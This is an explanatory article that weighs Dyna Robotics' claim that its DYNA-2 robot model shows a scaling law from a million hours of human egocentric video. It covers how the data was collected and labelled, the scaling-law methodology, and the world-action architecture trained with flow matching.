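# DYNA-2 and the claim of a robotics scaling law from human video

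## The announcement and the ideas needed to judge it

DYNA-2 is a computer model for controlling robots. Dyna Robotics, a company in Redwood City, California, announced it on 10 August 2026 and said it had trained the model on more than one million hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, usually with a camera on the head. In its press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) called the result the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". A scaling law is a formula that relates the amount of a resource used in training to how good the trained model is. If the company is right, a robot maker can improve its robots by filming more people at work, and can predict how much they will improve.

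Lindon Gao and York Yang founded Dyna with Jason Ma, a former research scientist at DeepMind. Gao and Yang had sold the shopping-cart company Caper AI for $350 million. Robots running Dyna's previous model, DYNA-1, work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, and the company told The Robot Report that they work 16 hours a day.

The company made several claims, which call for different evidence. One is a claim to be "first", although a group at NVIDIA had already announced a scaling law from 20,854 hours of human video in *EgoScale* (2026). Another is that robots get better "smoothly and predictably" as the model trains on more hours of human video, and that this happens "without hitting plateaus". "Predictably" means that someone with only the results from smaller amounts of video could have forecast the result at a million hours.

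The phrase "video data alone" can apply only to pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. In the same release, the company describes a few hours of "local fine-tuning" before a robot takes up a new task. This is post-training, a second and much smaller stage that uses data from that robot and task. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the company's description of a model that learns to predict the next action as well as the next video frame, because such a model needs a source of actions to learn from.

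Dyna published a technical report on its website. At launch, the company released no model weights, code or dataset, as the newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* pointed out, so nobody outside Dyna could rerun the training.

### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of accessible text of decent quality. Text also provides the answers needed for training, because a program can hide the next word, have the model guess it, and compare the guess with the original.

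A robot needs a different sort of example. The input is the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints at some moment, and the correct output is the movement a competent operator would make next. Engineers call a record of that movement an action label. Nobody collected action labels in bulk before roboticists wanted them.

The usual way to get them is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state. The data fits the robot very well because it comes from that robot, but it is expensive because every hour recorded ties up a machine and a person. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t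 advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg said that eight hours of work yield eight hours of data.

Goldberg (2025) also gave the best-known estimate of the shortage, in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. He wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model, whereas the largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which had taken most of a year to collect. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 100,000 years. This figure is as much a provocation as a forecast, because it assumes that nobody builds more recording stations and that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Nobody knows how much a robot needs, though Goldberg suspects it is more.

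The data shortage is real. In September 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks was 3,500 hours. A million hours is nearly 300 times that. By Dyna's conversion, it is also about 170 years of waking life, which is less than 1/500 of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Jason Ma acknowledged the shortage in TMTPost's *对话Dyna Robotics*, a Chinese-language interview from October 2026. He placed robotics somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and said that robots still have less data than language models had at the GPT-3 stage.

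Simulation is one way around the problem, and it works well for walking. The humanoid maker Figure had a virtual copy of its robot practise walking millions of times, and the trained model then worked on the real robot. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends so much on friction, small deformations and exactly where two surfaces touch. This has led to interest in recording people instead. Filming someone cleaning a kitchen requires no robot, and the filmed work is useful in itself. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean any apartment in New York for free. Its cleaners wore caps with cameras under the brims, and Shift planned to sell the footage to robotics companies.

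### From human hands to robot hands

Robots can't directly copy what people do in videos because their bodies are different. Roboticists call the physical form of whatever is acting its embodiment, which may be a human hand, a two-finger gripper or a five-fingered robot hand. Someone opening a jar rolls the lid between thumb and fingers and feels when it loosens. A two-finger gripper can only open and close, so it has to grip the lid, turn the whole wrist, let go and start again. It can't copy the human motion joint by joint because it doesn't have the same joints. But it might still learn more general things from the video, such as where to reach, in what order to do things, and how a cloth or a lid will move when pushed.

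Ordinary video also lacks the action labels. It shows a hand from one side, in two dimensions, and doesn't show how hard the fingers press. A year before DYNA-2, Goldberg wrote that software can track hands approximately, but that the errors make the result unreliable for teaching robots. He expected no solution in the foreseeable future to the problem of recovering precise finger motion from flat images. His objection is serious, but it concerns precision. A model might still learn from a very large amount of imprecise data, and a small amount of precise teleoperation data could then refine what it learned. Whether this works is an empirical question, and Dyna's claim implies that it does.

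Dyna's hardware reflects the same worry. Ma told TMTPost that if pre-training learns from people, then the more human the robot's shape, the better the transfer. The company settled on a half-humanoid on a mobile base, without legs or five-fingered hands, which he considers too immature to put to work. He presented the link between shape and transfer as reasoning from first principles. It is plausible, but it also implies that a scaling law measured on one body need not have the same slope on another.

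DYNA-2 differs from DYNA-1 in the kind of model it is as well as in its data. DYNA-1 was a vision-language-action model, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as a model trained on images or video paired with text and then adapted to produce movements. DYNA-2 is a world-action model, which predicts future video and future actions together. Dyna also calls a test zero-shot when there has been no training on the robot, task or site in question. A robot may have been trained on the task and be new only to the building, so it is worth checking which of these was new in each test.

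### What a scaling law is

The modern idea comes from language models. During training a model makes predictions, and its loss is a number that rises with how wrong they are. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell as a power of three quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data and the amount of computation. For data the relation has the form

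y = a·D^b

where D is the amount of data, y is the loss or some other measure of error, a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. When error falls with more data, b is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log D, which is the equation of a straight line, so a power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is straight, with slope b.

Suppose a model predicts from video where a hand will be one second later, and its average error in centimetres is y = 8·D^(−0.3), where D is the number of hours of video.

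| Hours of video | Average miss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 cm |
| 100 | 2.0 cm |
| 1,000 | 1.0 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.5 cm |

Each tenfold increase in video halves the miss. The first halving takes 90 extra hours of video, and the last takes 9,000. A company can therefore truthfully report steady gains without a plateau even though each gain requires ten times as much extra video as the one before. Language models improve more slowly than this example. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.095 for data, so doubling the data lowered the loss by roughly 6%, and ten times the data lowered it by about a fifth.

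Real curves probably also have a floor, because some of what happens next is unpredictable however much data a model has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes such a floor as a constant in its definition of a scaling law. It warns readers to treat the law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they studied but wrote that it must come eventually. Dyna's release repeats their phrase "smoothly and predictably", which they used on the condition that model size, data and computation grow together. They found that returns diminish if the data grows while the model stays the same size.

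The 2020 scaling results for language models produced clean, straight curves, but the advice drawn from them was wrong. They implied that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used results from more than 400 models to conclude that the two should grow equally, by a little over three times each. It attributed part of the disagreement to the training schedule, which makes large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones later. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run in the 2020 work. A model inspected partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

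Hoffmann's team then tested its law against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The law predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much data, would do better with the same computing budget. The team trained such a model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

### What a scaling claim has to answer

Published scaling laws are often hard to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 gave a formula but only 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or saved models. They drew up a long checklist for researchers. For a reader of a claim like Dyna's, a shorter one will do:

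- What did the researchers vary?
- What did they hold fixed?
- What did they measure?
- Over what range?
- How well does the curve predict points that played no part in drawing it?

Dyna varied the number of hours of video, but collections of the same length can differ greatly in content. *Scaling Blind* compares an hour of one person folding shirts with an hour of footage combined from a hundred people in a hundred kitchens. Both count the same on the horizontal axis. Larger collections usually include more people, places and tasks, so the curve may partly reflect the effect of variety. Filming more of the same might therefore not extend it.

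What the curve is evidence for depends on what was held fixed. If the model that saw more video was also larger or trained for longer, the improvement cannot be attributed to the video. The post-training data must also stay the same, because a robot may perform better as a result of better post-training data.

Robotics differs most from language in how researchers measure results. Most scaling studies track loss. The nearest equivalent for a robot is action error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded movements, which researchers compute on stored data without moving a robot. In its release, Dyna refers instead to "robot performance", which may not improve in step with action error. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. If the robot in the invented example above had to come within one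 centimetre of a handle to grasp it, it would mostly fail at 10 and 100 hours and begin to succeed at around 1,000. Its success rate would jump suddenly even though the error had been falling at the same rate throughout. A success rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot follow a rising power law indefinitely.

The claim "without hitting plateaus" can only describe the amounts of video that Dyna tried. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be trusted beyond the data used to fit it. Among the papers that reported how many data points they used to fit a law, the number ranged from four to several hundred. Dyna compared four pre-training budgets, which is the low end of that range.

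More than one curve can fit a small number of points. The first three rows of the table also roughly fit y = 0.3 + 8.5·D^(−0.36), a formula with a floor of 0.3 centimetres. It gives 4.0, 1.9 and 1.0 centimetres, and with any ordinary measurement noise nobody could tell the two formulas apart from those rows. At a million hours, the original formula predicts a miss of 0.13 centimetres and the new one 0.36. The original reaches 0.2 centimetres at about 220,000 hours, but the new one never does because 0.2 is below its floor.

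The same thing happens with real data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, re-examined four sets of language-model results and looked for curves that matched the observations at least as well as the one the standard fitting method returns. When they extended those curves well past the data, the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Extrapolations from a straight line on logarithmic axes vary less, because the line has only two adjustable numbers and their formula has five. But using a straight line means assuming that the loss has no floor, which is the point in dispute when the claim is that there are no plateaus. A stricter check is to fit the curve to the smaller training runs only, record its prediction for the largest, and then compare that with the actual result, much as Hoffmann's team did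 with Chinchilla.

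## Identify what was scaled

Dyna set out to vary only the number of hours of human video in pre-training. It trained DYNA-2 with budgets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. The meaning of any difference in results between budgets depends on how the company chose and labelled the footage, and on what else changed from one budget to the next.

### How Dyna built the rungs

According to Dyna's technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, the four sets are nested. Each larger set contains all of the one before it and adds nine times as much new footage, so the 10,000-hour set is the 1,000-hour set plus 9,000 new hours. The mix of sources is the same in every set. Dyna then tested all four models on 100 hours of video that none of them had trained on.

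Dyna's four sets are nested, with fixed proportions, which rules out a change in content as the explanation for better results with more video. If the sets had been unrelated, the smallest might have come mostly from a supplier that films restaurant kitchens, while the largest also included laundries and workshops. The model trained on more video would then do better on a test that included laundries, and nobody could tell whether the quantity or the content was responsible.

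It doesn't rule out luck. If the 1,000-hour set happened to be a poor sample of its sources, the improvement from that set to the next size up would look larger than it should, and measuring the error would require drawing repeated samples. Training results also vary from run to run. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment on human video, trained with three random seeds and reported the spread.

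Nesting also leaves open how the variety of the footage grew. If a million hours were spread evenly over 50,000 scenes, each scene would have 20 hours. A 1,000-hour subset could then take 72 seconds from every scene or all 20 hours from 50 scenes. Either subset could be nested in the larger ones and keep the same proportions by source. But adding hours to the first would add more footage of scenes already included, while adding hours to the second would add new scenes.

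The 100-hour test set shares no footage with the training sets, but it may share people and rooms with them. The more hours Dyna trained on, the more likely it is that the training data included a given test kitchen, filmed on another day. Some of the improvement on human video could therefore come from these repeated people and rooms, unless Dyna excluded the test households and workplaces from training. The tests on robot data avoid this problem because pre-training included no robot footage.

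The range is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives it as four, probably by counting the dataset sizes instead of the steps between them. The company equates a million hours to "170 years of continuous waking experience", which is correct at 16 waking hours a day (62,500 days, or 171 years). At 24 hours a day, it would be 114 years.

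### Who filmed the video

The footage shows people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things. The same newsletter reports that it came from Dyna's own operation and its data partners. *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that reads much like an advertisement, names Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley data company, as the largest supplier. The article's figures appear to be Maxinsights' own, and they cover its whole business, which also serves Google DeepMind, Figure and other robotics customers.

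More than 5,000 people wear cameras for Maxinsights, in over 2,000 environments and 50,000 scenes. They include restaurant cooks, factory workers, fruit pickers, mechanics, carers and people doing their own housework. Together they can film 450,000 hours a month, or about 90 hours each. At that rate, a million hours would take a little over two months, and Dyna's next goal of ten million hours would take just under two years.

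Dyna relied on suppliers who pay people to film. In the press release, Jason Ma said that "action data is scarce, but video is everywhere". That is true of video in general, but 新智元 says that almost none of the billions of hours on the internet show work from the viewpoint of the person's hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an open project led by Juncheng Ma and unconnected with Dyna's launch, did assemble 50,000 hours of egocentric video, about four-fifths of it from the internet. Dyna's approach is cheaper than the data collection it replaced, but the video still has to be organised and bought.

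### Cleaning

Raw footage from a head camera includes walking between rooms, waiting, and stretches when the hands are out of view. Suppliers and researchers remove much of this, so the number of hours depends on whether they count before or after doing so. Ma and colleagues began with 104,289 hours. They kept clips in which at least one hand was visible, cut them wherever the estimated position of a hand or the camera jumped abruptly, and trimmed stretches in which the hands were idle. They discarded any clip in which the hands moved less than 70% of the time.

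The share of video kept was 98% for one collection, 40% for another and 17% for a third, although some of that reduction came from selecting a final set of exactly 50,000 hours. Yuan and colleagues kept about 1,850 hours of human video from 18,000 hours of recordings, or roughly a tenth.

Dyna's press release doesn't specify whether the million hours were counted before or after cleaning. A million raw hours would leave about 480,000 usable hours at *Open-HumanWAM*'s yield, and about 100,000 at *EgoStudy*'s. However, Maxinsights checks its recordings before delivery. It has automated 98% of its quality checks, and its staff handle the cases the software flags as doubtful, then use their corrections to train the next version.

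### How footage becomes action labels

Because video comes without action labels, Dyna's annotation starts with software that estimates the hand's 3D position from the 2D image. Dyna then derives pseudo-action labels from these estimates, which the newsletter describes as wrist poses and grasp signals. A wrist pose is the wrist's position and orientation, and a grasp signal records how far the hand is open or closed.

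*Open-HumanWAM* gives a public recipe of the same general kind, in enough detail to follow. For each hand at each moment, the label has eight numbers: three for the wrist's position, four for its orientation and one for how open the hand is. Two hands make sixteen. The project expresses the wrist's position relative to the camera, so that the numbers match what the picture shows, and it converts every source to the same set of axes because different tracking systems define "up" and "forward" differently. It then calculates the openness of the hand from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

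g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. If the gap is 1 cm for a closed hand and 11 cm for an open one, a gap of 6 cm gives g = 0.5. This suits a two-finger gripper well, but it discards nearly everything the other three fingers do.

Another team could reasonably choose a different recipe. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the wrist had moved since the start of the clip, using the camera's direction at that first moment. If a person turns their head while keeping a cup still, this method records no movement, whereas the camera-relative method records movement because the cup has moved within the picture. They also recorded the pose of all five fingertips, and needed 108 numbers where *Open-HumanWAM* needed 16.

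The phrase "video data alone rather than scarce action data" in Dyna Robotics' press release can be confusing. The company used no robot actions in pre-training, but the model did learn from human actions, which software estimated from the video. The pre-training therefore used action data, but no teleoperation data.

Neither the newsletter nor the press release specifies how many of the million hours carried such labels. Dyna had labels for at least 250,000 hours. In a separate experiment on unlabelled video, it held the labelled portion at that amount and added as much as 750,000 hours that the model used only for predicting video. The two amounts total a million, so 250,000 hours may have been all the labelled video the company had, or it may have ignored the labels on the rest for the experiment. The newsletter describes hand tracking and pseudo-action labels as the annotation for the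 whole dataset, which favours the second reading.

How much of the footage Dyna labelled matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result. If it labelled everything, footage and labels grew together at every step, so the scaling runs alone can't show which of them helped. If it labelled only a quarter, a competitor could repeat the result with far less hand tracking.

### What Dyna held fixed

For the tests on physical robots, Dyna post-trained the model from each rung in the same way, using the same robot data, at most 10 hours per task. Differences between rungs in those tests therefore come from pre-training.

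Neither the press release nor the newsletter's summary of the technical report gives the model size, number of training steps or amount of computation used for pre-training at the four budgets. The newsletter says that Dyna trained "one model" at all four, which suggests that the size stayed the same. The release mentions "matched training steps", but only for the comparison between DYNA-1 and DYNA-2.

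The number of training steps matters because a model can train on the same video many times. Suppose Dyna gave every rung enough steps to get through a million hours of video. The model on the top rung would see each hour once, and the model on the bottom rung would see each of its hours 1,000 times. All four models would use the same amount of computation, so more data would mean less repetition, and any gain would come from the new footage. The comparison could still overstate the top rung's advantage, however, because a model that sees the same clips 1,000 times may start to memorise them and might have done better with less training.

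Now suppose that every model went through its own set once. The model with the most video would train for 1,000 times as many steps as the one with the least, using 1,000 times as much computation. It would probably do better even if some of the extra video were worthless, because it had trained for longer. The gain would then reflect both more data and more training, and a company that bought the video without paying for the extra computation shouldn't expect the same gain.

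All four models could also have trained for the same number of steps, but only enough to get through 100,000 hours of video. The model with a million hours would then have seen about a tenth of its footage, and Dyna could still truthfully report a million hours in the training set. Training for so few steps would also make the last part of the curve look flatter than it would with longer training.

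If the model also grew at each step, the curve would combine three effects. It could still be useful, because a company planning its next model may care most about the combined effect. But it would be a scaling law for the whole training budget, whereas Dyna describes its law as one for human data.

Other groups have shown that the stricter experiment is possible. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan and colleagues trained models on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of their human video, with the same number of steps and the same number of examples in each step. They also mixed in a fixed share of robot data, so every model trained on the same number of robot examples. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese company JD, varied the share of a 53,000-hour collection of human video while holding the robot data constant. Both found that more human video improved the robot model without extra robot data, and in *EgoStudy*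 without extra training steps. These results make Dyna's reading of its own curve more plausible, but they can't show how much of the gain between 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours came from the video.

### What the million hours leave out

DYNA-2's backbone, or main network, is a video-diffusion model, which generates video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Developers can train such a model from scratch, but they usually start from one already trained on a large, general collection of video. The world-action model in *EgoStudy*, for instance, started from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Dyna likewise built DYNA-1 on the pretrained vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B.

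Dyna's press release calls DYNA-2 "built on video generation" but doesn't name a starting model. If there was one, the million hours include only the video Dyna added. The comparison between the four models would still be fair, because they would all have had the same start. But the result at 1,000 hours would show what that much video adds to a model that can already predict, to some extent, how cloth falls and doors swing, rather than what a robot model can learn from 1,000 hours alone. A developer starting from an untrained network should expect worse results, at least with the smaller amounts of video.

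A general video generator would also complicate the company's statement that DYNA-2 learned "without seeing a single frame of robot data in pre-training". Videos of robots are common on the internet, so a model trained on a broad sample of internet video has probably seen some, though without any record of the robots' movements.

The pseudo-action labels also depend on data outside the million hours. Maxinsights developed its tracking software with more than two billion frames of human poses, human corrections and high-precision reference measurements, and the labels could not have been made without this or similar data.

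### Hours, variety and label quality

Ma and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging a dataset to separate the effect of hours from the effect of variety. In one, they added hours while keeping the range of tasks and scenes fixed, and in the other, they widened the range as they added hours. Robot performance improved in both cases, but more steeply when the range widened.

*EgoStudy* reached a similar conclusion by comparing two models trained on similar amounts of video. One learned from EgoDex, a collection of videos of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, and the other from several collections. The EgoDex model's errors in predicting the movement of a robot's wrist were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as the other model's. That gap is too large to attribute confidently to variety, and *EgoStudy* cautions that the robot training also differed between the two models. Even so, both studies suggest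 that a million hours from a few hundred laundries would be less useful than Dyna's million hours.

The labels can improve without more filming. Yuan and colleagues got lower errors by cutting recordings into complete actions, and again by replacing two-word captions with detailed ones. As they added more human video, their models became better at predicting where a robot's wrist would go, but showed no consistent improvement in predicting how the wrist would turn or what the fingers would do. They suspect a combination of tracking errors and the physical differences between human and robot hands.

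Tracking errors are a plausible cause because more footage corrects for only some of them. If the software places a thumb slightly too far left in one clip and too far right in the next, the errors tend to cancel out as footage accumulates. But when someone grips an object, it hides some of their fingers, and the software has to estimate where they are. If those estimates are wrong in the same way each time, a model trained on a million hours learns the same mistake as one trained on 1,000.

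## Follow how human video becomes robot action

For each labelled clip in pre-training, DYNA-2 predicts what the camera will record next and how the hands will move. Dyna built the network around the first prediction and attached the second to it.

### Why start from video

A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as DYNA-1 starts from a network that learned to connect pictures with words. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* objects that such a network learns to describe the world, not to predict how it changes. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) give the example of a VLA that can follow the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it knows her face from the web and learned from robot data how to move a can. The same model fails at untying a shoelace if the robot data didn't include that task. A network trained on video has at least seen how a lace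 moves when someone pulls it.

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the argument with DreamZero, a world-action model built on a 14-billion-parameter video generator. They trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, then tested it in new places with new objects. On familiar kinds of task, DreamZero completed 62.2% of each task on average. The best VLA completed 27.4%, although it had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before the same 500 hours. On ten tasks absent from the training data, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

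DreamZero's advantage over the VLAs was less consistent after post-training on single tasks. DreamZero was still well ahead at packing fruit, but about level at folding shirts and clearing tables. This is relevant to Dyna, whose robots do a lot of folding and are post-trained for it.

### How the two parts connect

DYNA-2's backbone is a transformer, a network that splits its input into pieces called tokens and updates them layer by layer. In each layer, attention lets a token draw information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones. Dyna used a mixture of transformers, in which video tokens pass through one stack of layers and action tokens through another, with attention connecting the two. The action tokens represent an action chunk, a short sequence of upcoming movements that the model produces at once.

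gmagazine, in a repost of an account of Dyna's technical report by the AI news site MarkTechPost, gives the connections in enough detail to lay them out:

| Tokens | Draw on | Have no direct access to |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The written instruction; earlier video | Later video |
| Action | The rest of the action chunk; video already recorded; readings of the body's position | The written instruction; the noisy future video |

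The restriction on video, called causal masking, suits a robot because frames arrive in order, and the computer can store its work on old frames instead of repeating it for each new one. Within an action chunk, attention runs both ways, so an early movement can depend on a later one. This helps when a reach has to end at a handle, because the right way to start depends on the angle the hand must arrive at.

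The instruction reaches the action stack indirectly. If someone tells the robot to fold the blue towel, the words affect how the video stack represents the scene, and the action stack uses that representation. Body-position readings, such as joint angles, go straight to the action stack. The robot needs them because a camera may not show exactly how far its elbow has bent.

The action stack also has fewer layers than the video stack and connects to it early on. Dyna's team found that this made the robot respond faster without making it perform worse.

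### Flow matching

Both stacks learn by flow matching, a method of training a network to turn random noise into a plausible prediction. Training starts with a real example, x₁, which could be a few seconds of compressed video or a list of hand positions. The computer draws random numbers x₀ of the same size and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at t = 1 it is the real example. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, with a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and some context c, such as the preceding video, and has to predict that velocity. Its loss is

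L = E ‖u(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

where u is the network's prediction and E means the average over many examples, draws of noise and values of t.

Suppose the correct hand opening is 0.6 and the random number is −0.4. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.15. The correct velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 units of time gives −0.15 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.6, the correct value.

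When the trained model is in use, there is no real example to mix in. The computer starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves the numbers a little in that direction, and repeats until t reaches 1.

This takes more work than predicting the movement directly, but it avoids a problem with direct prediction. Suppose a cup is in the way, and people in the training video pass it on the left (−1) as often as on the right (+1). A network that minimises squared error on a direct prediction will output the average, 0, which sends the hand into the cup. With flow matching, if the starting noise is 0.5, the first predicted velocity also points towards 0. But after a few small steps the value is still above 0, which fits a pass on the right better than one on the left, so the predicted velocity turns towards +1. Starting points below 0 end up on the left.

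The small steps take time, but a single large step from 0.5 would have landed on 0, in the cup. Using fewer steps therefore usually requires further training.

### Two losses, one trunk

DYNA-2 has one loss for video and another for action. Written in the general form for models of this kind, with z for compressed video and a for actions, they are

L_video = E ‖u(z_t, t; past video, text) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

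L_action = E ‖w(a_s, s; past video with text, body position) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

L = L_video + λ·L_action

The letters t and s stand for the amount of mixing in each, and the weight λ sets how much the action loss counts. The two losses share a trunk, the layers that process the video already recorded. Training adjusts those layers to reduce errors in predicting both the next frames and the next movements. A clip without action labels can still contribute through the video loss.

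The future video z_t appears only in the first loss. gmagazine reports that the action network never takes it as an input, during training or afterwards. So if predicting video helps the robot, it does so through the trunk. To predict how a towel will hang when someone lifts a corner, the trunk has to represent where the corner is, what is holding it and which way the hand is moving. The action network needs much the same information.

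Causal masking completes this separation by preventing the current frame's tokens from drawing on later frames. Otherwise, information about the future would reach the action stack through those tokens, and the action stack would come to rely on information that isn't available when a real robot has to move. With the mask in place, a robot can leave out the future video without changing what the action stack receives.

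The video stack is still needed while the robot is working, because the current camera images have to pass through the trunk and the instruction can reach the action stack only that way. A diagram in the gmagazine repost labels the video branch "unused" at this stage, but the label can apply only to generating future video.

### Does DYNA-2 imagine before it acts?

DYNA-2 was trained to predict what would happen next, but a robot running it produces its movements without generating any future video. In Dyna Robotics' press release, Jason Ma called DYNA-2 a model that "imagines how the physical world moves before taking action". That is misleading about a robot at work, though it is a fairer description of the training.

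Speed is a good reason for the design. Dyna's full video model took 10.2 seconds on one H100, a data-centre chip, to generate three seconds of video from three cameras. A robot that waited that long before every movement would be too slow to be useful. Dyna later trained a faster version that needs one step instead of 100 and takes 0.11 seconds, although its videos contain only about 75% as much motion as real footage.

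DreamZero comes much closer to Ma's description. It generates the next stretch of video together with the movements that go with it, which Ye and colleagues express as

p(video, action | past) = p(video | past) × p(action | past, video)

The first factor predicts what the camera will see, and the second infers which movements would produce that video. One network does both, trained with a single loss on video and action. After each action chunk, the computer replaces the generated frames with real ones so that errors don't build up. DreamZero's movements followed its videos closely, even when the videos were wrong, and most of its failures began with a mistake in the video. A better video generator should therefore improve the robot's performance.

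Running this on a robot took a lot of engineering. At first DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster, cutting the delay to 0.15 seconds. Part of the gain came from training the model to predict clean actions while the accompanying video was still mostly noise. That is a step towards Dyna's arrangement, in which the action stack gets no future video.

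They also found that leaving the video out of DreamZero would save little time, because actions and video pass through the same large network for the same number of steps. DYNA-2 probably saves more time by skipping the video, because its action stack is separate and shallower.

In March 2026, before Dyna, a group at Tsinghua University and the company Galaxea AI published Fast-WAM, a model that also trains with video prediction and then drops it. Fast-WAM could still do simulated tasks and fold real towels, according to *论文专题讲解:Fast-WAM* (charles2530, 2026), a blogger's notes on the work. *M²-WAM* (2026) builds on that model and describes another successor, Faster-WAM, which restores a selective link between predicted video and action. Researchers evidently still disagree about whether predicted video helps a robot while it works.

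Comparing published models can't easily settle the question, because they usually differ in several ways at once. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a framework at Stanford to deal with this. They started from a 5-billion-parameter video generator, trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, and added an action network through a mixture of transformers. The same system can generate video and action together, video first, action first, or each separately. DYNA-2 works most like the last of these.

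In OpenWAM's best-known result, from the video-first setting, training on robot video and adapting the generator to work forwards in time raised the success rate on a simulated set of long tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%. An ordinary video generator was evidently not enough on its own. But OpenWAM's extra video showed robots, while DYNA-2's showed people, so this result doesn't establish how much human video would achieve.

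Dyna's approach makes it harder to find out why a robot failed. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts video along with its actions, so engineers can see what outcome it predicted. In one failed simulation, it correctly predicted that its movements would leave the blocks in the wrong order, which means it needed better action selection. In another, with unfamiliar surroundings, the predicted scene drifted away from the actual one, so the prediction itself had to improve. Dyna's engineers could have DYNA-2 generate a video too, but the action stack wouldn't have used it, so the video might show a hand going left of the cup while the robot goes right.

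### From a wrist to a gripper

Suppose a cook picks up a towel in one of Dyna's clips. In one second, the cook's right wrist moves 12 cm forward and 5 cm down, and the thumb and fingers close. Hand-tracking software turns these movements into pseudo-action labels.

During pre-training, the computer treats the start of the clip as the past and adds noise to the rest. The video stack learns to predict the towel bunching up and leaving the table, and the action stack learns to predict the 12 cm, the 5 cm and the closing hand. From many such clips, the network learns that hands approach cloth from above, slow down before contact, and close before they lift.

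Most of this also applies to a robot. An arm with a gripper has something like a wrist, and the gripper opens and closes. Dyna's standard arms have six joints each, which is just enough to put a gripper at any position and angle within reach. So even before any training on robot data, the model can predict a movement from a robot's camera image. Researchers can then compare its prediction with the movement the robot's operator made.

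Such a prediction isn't yet reliable enough to run a robot. The robot's camera is in a different place, its metal arms differ from the cook's, and its gripper has to close further on a thin towel than on a thick one. Post-training on recordings from the robot deals with these differences. Dyna used no human video at this stage and added no separate step to match human movements with robot ones. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes how JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 instead converts both into a shared format.

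After post-training, the robot works in a loop. Each cycle starts with the current camera images, the robot's joint positions, and a person's instruction, such as "pick up the towel". The trunk processes the images and the instruction. The action stack then starts from random numbers and turns them, step by step, into an action chunk such as "forward, down, close, lift". The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the loop repeats with new images.

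How much a robot has to learn in post-training depends on its body. Ma said he expects a more human shape to improve transfer, in an interview with the podcast Silicon Valley 101 that TMTPost published in October 2026. By that reasoning, a five-fingered hand should benefit more from DYNA-2's pre-training than a gripper, because it would look more like the hands in the video and could hold things in the same ways.

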